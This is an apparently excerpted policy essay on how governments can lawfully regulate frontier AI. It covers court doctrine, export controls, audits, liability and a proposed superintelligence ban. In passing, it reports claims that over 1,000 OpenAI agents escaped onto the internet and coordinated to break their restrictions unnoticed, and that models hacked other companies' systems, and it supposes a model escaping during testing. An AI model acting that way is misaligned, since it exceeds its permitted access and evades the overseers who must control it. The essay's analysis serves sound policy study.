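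In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose its place on US platforms. The law worked indirectly, by forbidding app stores and hosting companies to carry the app. The Nation (2025) called the decision very good news for AI regulation. That may be too hopeful, because the case depended on a foreign adversary's control of an app that collects Americans' data, and Congress had passed a statute on exactly that subject.

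Informal pressure can also violate the First Amendment. After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, the head of New York's Department of Financial Services, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association. The association alleged that she had privately offered an insurer leniency if it cut those ties. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the alleged conduct, if proven, would be unlawful, because officials may not coerce companies in order to punish someone else's views.

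The same department will oversee frontier developers from January 2027, but it couldn't use that power to make a cloud provider drop a developer for criticizing New York's AI law. The ruling would be less useful to OpenAI, which delayed GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request, because asking a company to hold back a product for safety reasons isn't obviously an attack on anyone's views.

### Old statutes and new orders

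Officials also need a law that gives them the power they are using. For 40 years, judges generally accepted a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The US Supreme Court ended this in 2024, so judges now interpret such statutes for themselves. Murdick and Daniels (2024), in *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers’ efforts*, saw this as an obstacle to regulating AI, which most existing statutes never mention.

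The main export-control statute, from 2018, covers the export, re-export and transfer of goods, software and technology. Renting out a chip doesn't easily fit any of these, and BIS had said that renting wasn't an export. The November 2026 rule mostly avoids this problem by requiring a license to ship the chip, which the statute plainly covers. The rule is more open to challenge where it treats a data center taking on a new customer as a "transfer" of chips that haven't moved.

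The June 2026 order against Anthropic raises a similar doubt. Giving a foreigner a model's weights would fit the legal concept of an export fairly well, but someone who asks Fable a question receives only the answer. The government would have had to show that the statute covered the answers or the use of the model. Anthropic complied, and the controls ended after 18 days, sooner than most lawsuits are resolved.

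Presidents can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets them regulate transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency. President Trump relied on it for his 2021 order on cloud customers, which is why that order, and the rule that the Commerce Department proposed under the order in 2024, covered only foreigners. The act could support identity checks on a company from Beijing, but not on a Texas company that rents chips in Virginia.

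Law360's *The Year Donald Trump Won Big At The High Court* describes a series of recent Supreme Court decisions that significantly expanded presidential authority. Emergency powers are a partial exception. In February 2026, the Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 doesn't authorize tariffs. Identity checks on foreign customers are much closer than tariffs to what the act describes, but requiring a license for every frontier model, including those that only Americans use, would stretch it much further.

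### The chokepoint state

Legal limits on official power do little if nobody can get a judge to apply them. The law professor J. Benton Heath thinks the administration prefers to govern in ways that avoid both courts and ordinary rulemaking. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Just Security, 2026), he uses the term "Chokepoint State" for a government that controls access to something everyone needs and uses that control to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. The idea draws on research by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman into how some countries gain power from their position in economic and information networks.

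Heath applies this to the executive order of June 2026. The order doesn't define the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model or limit how long that access lasts, so a model might never reach the public. Heath thinks the courts would quickly stop mandatory licensing without a basis in statute. A voluntary arrangement avoids that test, and large developers have a reason to accept it because it can protect them from smaller competitors.

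The executive order discussed in Heath's article contained no threat, but the export-control order against Anthropic showed that the government could make one. Congress also exempted export controls from the normal requirements for public comment and from the usual route to judicial review. A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers, but these claims are harder to win.

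The Protect Democracy Project's lawsuit over the testing framework shows how little outsiders can do. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group wants the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the companies taking part. But a freedom-of-information suit can produce only documents, so the framework would stay in place even if the group won completely. Developers that agreed to the framework are poorly placed to challenge it. A company that officials didn't choose as a trusted partner has more to complain about, but it may not know the criteria.

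Defenders of this discretion can reply that national security requires speed and secrecy. A model that finds thousands of software vulnerabilities could cause damage before an agency finished collecting public comments. Congress recognized that need when it exempted export controls from ordinary procedure. Judges also have little expertise in hacking.

The reply justifies issuing a first order quickly more than it justifies keeping judges out for months afterwards. The United States already has a court that reviews foreign intelligence surveillance in secret, so judicial review doesn't have to be public. The TikTok case suggests that judges will defer considerably to the government on national security once Congress has legislated. Heath doubts that making the framework mandatory would help, because it could further entrench the leading companies. Heath's doubt seems right if a statute merely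 gave officials the same discretion, but less so if it set criteria and let excluded companies appeal.

### The European Union's fair balance

The EU's Court of Justice asks whether a duty on an intermediary strikes a "fair balance" between the rights of everyone it affects. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), a Belgian group representing authors and composers wanted an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, indefinitely and at its own expense. The court ruled that EU law didn't allow such an order. The order would have violated a ban on general monitoring duties, and it would have restricted too heavily the provider's freedom to do business and its customers' rights to data protection and access to information.

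In *UPC Telekabel* (2014), the court accepted a narrower order. It held that an Austrian internet provider could be required to block a particular website that offered pirated films, even if the order didn't specify how. The provider could avoid penalties by showing that it had taken all reasonable measures. It wasn't allowed to block lawful material unnecessarily, and its customers had to be able to challenge the blocking in court.

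*Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022) shows how far the EU can go in turning firms into enforcers. Poland challenged a copyright law under which large sharing platforms, such as YouTube, must use their best efforts to keep out works that copyright owners have identified. The court accepted that many platforms could do this only by filtering uploads automatically. It upheld the law because copyright owners had to supply the relevant information first, and platforms didn't have to block anything whose legality they would need to assess themselves. A filter that couldn't adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones would violate freedom of expression.

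On this reasoning, an EU agency could give cloud providers a list of developers that had filed safety plans and require them to check large customers against it. Requiring them to judge whether a customer's model was dangerous would be much harder. The Digital Services Act, which now contains the ban on general monitoring, treats cloud computing as hosting, so a national law that made providers inspect every customer's files would probably violate the ban. Counting a customer's chips is different, because the count isn't information the customer has stored. The EU could repeal the ban by ordinary legislation, but any new duty would still have to strike a fair balance, because the court derives that test from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

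### Where the two systems agree

US and EU law differ most over monitoring that companies choose to do. The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't apply to a US provider that scans on its own initiative. EU privacy law binds companies as well as governments, so platforms there needed special permission to scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse material. A provider that began inspecting customers' work in both the US and the EU to please an AI agency might therefore break the law only in the EU.

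American and European courts are also wary of records that reveal how people live. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down an EU law that made phone and internet companies keep data on practically everyone's communications for at least six months, even though the data didn't include what people said. The US Supreme Court had a similar concern about phone location records in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. A list of the few companies that rent 20,000 chips at once raises that concern much less. Judges in both places would probably let an agency require such a list, provided that a company could contest a demand for anything more. But they wouldn't readily let the agency make providers search every customer's code to find the one building something dangerous.

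## Which instruments does a second-order duty permit?

A city that must keep restaurants from poisoning their customers may inspect kitchens and close a dirty one. It may not search the cooks' homes, even if that would make them more careful. A state that must get AI companies to act safely is limited in the same way. It can check any measure it is considering in five steps:

1. Somebody has a first-order duty that is real and enforceable. (A dinner guest ought to thank his host, but nobody may fine him for forgetting.)
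2. The measure would raise compliance with that duty.
3. No lighter measure would do as well.
4. The burden is fair to the firm that bears it, given how much harm the measure prevents, the firm's part in the danger and who pays.
5. The firm, and anyone else the decision harms, can contest it before someone who didn't make it.

A measure that fails any step is unjustified, though the state can often repair it, such as by paying compensation or adding an appeal. The steps resemble the proportionality tests that courts use, but they concern what a government ought to do, which may be less than its constitution allows. The state also needs a stronger case for more burdensome measures, because a mistaken ban could prevent the discovery of a cure for a disease, while a mistaken reporting rule creates some needless paperwork.

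### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a different way of ordering instruments, as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator tries to persuade a firm to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and at the top it suspends or revokes the firm's license. It moves back down when the firm cooperates. Most firms should comply near the base, partly because they know they could lose their license.

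Suppose a developer reports an incident two days late. Under the five steps, the regulator could impose a modest fine if the deadline was reasonable. Under the pyramid, the regulator should phone the developer the first time and fine it only if it reports late again. Starting with a call is often wiser, because a regulator that knows less than the companies it supervises depends on their goodwill.

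The US government roughly followed the pyramid in its June 2026 dispute with Anthropic, since officials reportedly began with a request and eased off once the company cooperated. But they skipped the middle levels and went straight from the request to an order that took Fable 5 offline worldwide.

The pyramid works only if the regulator can try again when its first measure fails. An inspector can warn a restaurant about a dirty sink and come back next week, but escalation is useless after a model has helped someone release a pathogen. For irreversible harms, the regulator must start higher up the pyramid, and the five steps are a better guide to how high. Legislators can use the five steps to decide which powers the law should contain, and regulators can then use the pyramid to decide which of those powers to use first against a particular firm.

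### A ladder of measures

| Measure | What the state must show | Who should bear the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | The danger is plausible, and somebody will check the reports | Developer |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Insiders know things the state can't easily learn otherwise | Both |
| Customer records | Large orders are a useful sign of risk, and small ones are exempt | Provider |
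| Outside audit | The state can't rely on the firm's own account, and competent auditors exist | Developer |
| Liability and insurance | Victims can prove who caused the harm, and the firm can pay | Developer; provider only if it knew |
| License before training or release | The harm would be grave and hard to reverse, and officials can tell safe from unsafe | Developer; provider checks that the license exists |
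| Denial of compute | This customer has broken a rule or hidden who it is | Provider, on the state's decision |
| Shutdown order | There is evidence of danger from this model now | Developer, with the provider as backup |
| Outright ban | No safeguard would be enough, and the definition excludes harmless systems | Developer |

The order is only approximate, since a one-day shutdown may burden a company less than a license that takes six months to get.

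Disclosure is the easiest instrument to justify because it helps resolve the uncertainty that makes the others hard to justify. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this problem as an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed to harm if they wait. It presents California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, provided that public bodies check what companies disclose.

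Whistleblower protection supplements disclosure and adds very little burden. An employee may know that a developer's managers ignored a bad test result, or that a cloud provider left a business partner out of its reports. The law should protect employees who take such information to the regulator, which can keep the companies' secrets.

A license to train needs more justification than a license to release, because before training there is no model to test and officials can judge only the developer's plans, security and past conduct. But a license to release can come too late to prevent incidents during internal use. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, recounts that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, coordinated to break their restrictions, and went unnoticed for nearly two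 weeks. A rule on internal use could address such incidents without requiring a license for every training run.

The cloud provider has the job of denying compute because it controls the chips. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to going further and building monitors into the chips. These would be a government-mandated security hole and, at worst, a way for the government to watch all AI computing. Users might also move to unmonitored hardware. The objection is convincing against chips that inspect their users' calculations, but much less so against a provider refusing one customer's booking on an agency's order.

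A shutdown order should normally go to the developer, which can switch off one model and leave the others running. In November 2026 California officials recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and that developers have independently verified ways to carry it out (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). This power would be of little use against a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

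### Private auditors

Outside examiners can discover what a company has no incentive to reveal. In the 1980s, an audit of American Airlines' booking system, which other airlines also used, found that it listed American's flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that American had built the system for this purpose. The example comes from *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California legislators considering AI audits.

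Ball's proposal would make private auditing central to AI regulation. The government would authorize and oversee several private bodies. A developer could choose to join one, which would check that the whole company met a heightened standard of care, including in its research practices and every model it built. In return, victims couldn't sue the developer when a customer misused its models. Ball wants the bodies to compete on cost and methods because he doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough.

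Competition could also reward leniency, since developers would prefer the body that scrutinized them least. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies paid by the sellers of mortgage securities gave top ratings to many that later failed. Ball includes safeguards against such leniency, but the reward he offers makes mistakes more serious. If a careless body certifies a careless developer, anyone a criminal harms using that developer's model loses their claim against the developer. Cordelli's objection to private rule applies fully here, because a private body's decision would determine what strangers were legally entitled to.

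California adopted the private auditors without the liability shield in SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. An auditor may charge developers market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending auditors over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor security. The final law omits a seven-member state commission that an earlier version would have created to write safety standards. The bill's outside sponsor was Fathom, an organization where Ball had been a fellow, and several tech trade associations opposed the bill.

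Developers don't have to hire one of these auditors. If a developer does hire one and someone later sues over harm from its model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is fairer to victims than Ball's shield, because a court can still find that the auditor missed something, but it gives developers less reason to hire an auditor. The ban on payment by results also doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year.

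The law gave the agency until January 2028 to publish its criteria. Nine days after signing it, Newsom moved the deadline to May 1, 2027, in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He also asked officials whether large developers should have to keep auditors on site, whether auditors should verify the developers' safety reports, and whether each frontier model should have a tested "kill switch". The November recommendations addressed much of this by calling for mandatory independent testing throughout training and use, against standards set by the state. By December 1, four legislators had drafted bills based on them, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*.

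Two developers had meanwhile voluntarily given outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of the nonprofit METR would have access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

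Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The access is similar, but bank examiners work for the government and the bank can't refuse them. Embedded evaluators who depend on the developer's agreement are most at risk of losing access when their findings would damage the developer most. Still, these arrangements give lawmakers evidence about how much access evaluators need and whether that access leads to leaks, which would be hard to learn from a statute.

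Mandatory audits of the largest developers pass the five steps fairly easily. They cost little compared with training a frontier model, and no lighter measure shows whether a company is reporting honestly. Anthropic has moved toward supporting them. In 2024 it expected the law to require outside testing eventually but said the standards weren't ready. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with the power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's proposal would let evaluators see unredacted risk reports and publish their disagreements. The main doubt is whether there are enough competent auditors. Without them, mandatory audits would produce certificates that are poor evidence of compliance.

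### Liability instead of rules

A state could also let companies decide how careful to be and hold them liable for harm they cause. Ball calls this the default system for frontier AI in the United States. Under negligence law, a victim must generally show that the developer took less care than the court considers adequate and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay however careful it had been.

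The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risk, and it avoids the expense of supervising everyone because courts get involved only after harm. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for all the damage, or when victims probably wouldn't sue, perhaps because they couldn't tell who had harmed them. Frontier AI is a mixed case because developers know more than regulators, but the worst harms could exceed developers' wealth, and it may be hard to prove that a criminal learned something from a particular model.

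The limit on what companies can pay also weakens their incentive to take care. Suppose a precaution would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It is worth

$1 trillion × 1/2,000 = $500 million

to the public. A developer with assets of $50 billion can't lose more than that, so the same precaution saves it only $25 million. If the precaution costs $100 million, the threat of a lawsuit won't persuade the developer to take it.

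As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one. The developer would then pay for some of the risk while it could still afford to. Courts would have to estimate how close the accident came to a catastrophe, and the damages would not help if the catastrophe happened first.

Ball also objects that most lawsuits end in settlement or dismissal, so courts set few precedents, and that juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Only about half the money goes to victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme that compensates people for vaccine injuries. He argues that AI will be like electricity or the telephone, and victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company. He would still hold a developer liable if its model escaped during testing and started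 defrauding people.

The comparison to a phone company fits a compute provider better than a developer. A phone company carries whatever its customers say, but a chatbot writes its own answers, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks that fall mainly to developers. A developer that could easily have blocked a recipe for a pathogen seems to owe something to the people the pathogen harms.

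Mandatory insurance would help ensure that victims get paid, and insurers might demand better precautions. But insurers need to be able to estimate roughly how likely claims are. In the 1980s, uncertainty about lawsuits left vaccine makers, day-care providers and town governments unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to find any. Similar uncertainty could force small AI developers out of business while the largest covered their own losses.

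Liability is therefore a sensible supplement to rules, especially for frequent and traceable harms such as fraud, but it cannot replace them for the disasters that frontier laws are meant to prevent.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on September 3, 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, and they released its text later that month. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

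Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Fortune's account of the later text describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. The difference matters because a model that matches people on a wide range of tasks is much easier to find today than one that exceeds them.

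The sponsors argue that the industry has lost control of its products. Besides the escaped agents at OpenAI, they cite admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had hacked into other companies' systems. They also say they are holding developers to their own promises, since all three had said they would pause or stop if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Some of the bill's supporters work at the leading companies. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path.

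ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called the ban a profound mistake that would sacrifice lower prices and medical breakthroughs. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects more specifically to the bill's definition of what it bans. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" characteristics, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that current models can automate such research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw existing models. Earlier in November, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous rate on well-specified tasks, and had attributed most of the speedup to AI's role in research.

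Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent. Recklessness is an ordinary standard in criminal law, and a reasonable one when people knowingly take grave risks. But it becomes harsh when nobody can tell what "greatly accelerate" means, because an engineer would have to guess whether the phrase applied to her model.

The ban on systems that could overthrow humanity passes the first of the five steps more easily than any other measure on the ladder. If such a system were possible and nobody could control it, building one would clearly wrong everyone else. The ban on precursors is much harder to justify. The ability to speed up research can lead to superintelligence, but also to ordinary advances such as better batteries, and lighter measures, such as audits of how developers use AI in their own research, might control the danger. The words "possess" and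 "fund" could also cover investors and cloud providers that store a customer's model without being able to examine it. A provider should be punishable only if it knew what it was storing.

The bill was unlikely to pass in the Congress that received it, but its central concern has spread. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly designs better AI), and thinks it might attract Republicans. California's November recommendations would give the state power to cap the practice rather than ban it. A cap fits the third step better than a ban because officials could tighten it as evidence accumulated. Someone would still have to measure how much of a developer's research AI is doing, which only the developer can easily see.

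### Building the state first

Some people who take the dangers seriously would postpone most binding rules. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost any amount of money preparing to regulate well, by hiring experts, securing access to information and obtaining flexible legal powers. These preparations take years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will be too late to act competently.

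They argue against early rules because governments are bad at predicting technology and rules are hard to remove. For example, a 1992 US law on home audio recording became mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed, because people began using personal computers. They also reject strict precaution, because advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war as well as cause a catastrophe. But they don't support leaving everything to the market either, pointing out that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons.

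Public spending on expertise easily passes the fairness step because taxpayers bear the burden, not one unlucky company. But it doesn't by itself make any developer comply. Winter and Bullock accept that stronger rules may become necessary if dire risks appear. They published their essay in April 2026, before the incidents that Sanders and Newsom cite. Those incidents strengthen the case for audits and shutdown powers, though a government without capable staff would use either badly. The preparation Winter and Bullock recommend is most urgent for licenses and bans, because those depend most on officials' judgment.

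### The 20,000 chips, twice

Suppose that officials have two estimates of the danger from the model in the running example. The modest one is a 1-in-100 chance that criminals will use it to do $1 billion of damage. The catastrophic one is the earlier figure of 100 expected deaths, from a 1-in-10,000 chance that it will help a terrorist kill a million people. Valuing each death at $10 million, a round figure close to those US agencies use, the expected harms are

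$1 billion × 1/100 = $10 million, and

100 deaths × $10 million = $1 billion.

The table compares what five measures might cost with the harm each would prevent by itself. All the costs and percentages are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Harm prevented, modest estimate | Harm prevented, catastrophic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and incident reports | $200,000 | 5% | $500,000 | $50 million |
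| Provider's check on the customer | $100,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Outside audit | $2 million | 25% | $2.5 million | $250 million |
| License to release, with a three-month delay | $200 million | 80% | $8 million | $800 million |
| Refusal of the chips | $500 million | 100% | $10 million | $1 billion |

The plan, the customer check and the audit are worth their cost on either estimate, though the audit's benefit barely exceeds its cost on the modest one. The license is worth its cost only on the catastrophic estimate, where it prevents four times as much harm as it costs. On the modest estimate, it costs 25 times as much as the harm it prevents. It breaks even at an expected harm of $250 million, equivalent to a 1-in-40,000 chance of killing a million people.

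Under the catastrophic estimate, refusing the chips also prevents more harm than it costs, but it fails the third and fourth steps. Compared with the license, it costs another $300 million to prevent another $200 million of harm. It does even worse if customers can rent chips abroad. If half did so, refusal would remove only 50% of the risk, while a license to sell the model at home would apply wherever the developer had trained it. A ban on all runs of this size would need even stronger evidence, because the catastrophic estimate would have to be right for most of them, not just this one.

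Someone who objects to putting a price on lives might reasonably insist that the developer reduce the danger further or not train the model at all, because the license still leaves 20 expected deaths. Someone who expects the model to help find a drug that saves thousands would give the delay more weight than it has in the table.

Liability becomes less useful as the estimated harm grows. A developer with $50 billion could pay for $1 billion of damage in full. If a million people died, at $10 million per death, the damage would be $10 trillion, and the developer could pay only 0.5% of it.

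Whether a brief shutdown is justified depends more on specific evidence than on either estimate. Stopping the run for two days costs $1.92 million in rent, about as much as the audit. That would be a waste if the agency did it at random, but reasonable if the provider had just discovered that the customer had lied about its identity.

An audit can narrow the gap between the two estimates. If testers find that the model guides novices through making a pathogen, the agency has grounds to block its release, whatever the earlier estimates were. If they find nothing alarming, a three-month delay becomes much harder to defend. Either way, the developer should be able to see and challenge the agency's estimate, because a small change in that estimate can determine whether a delay that costs $200 million is justified.
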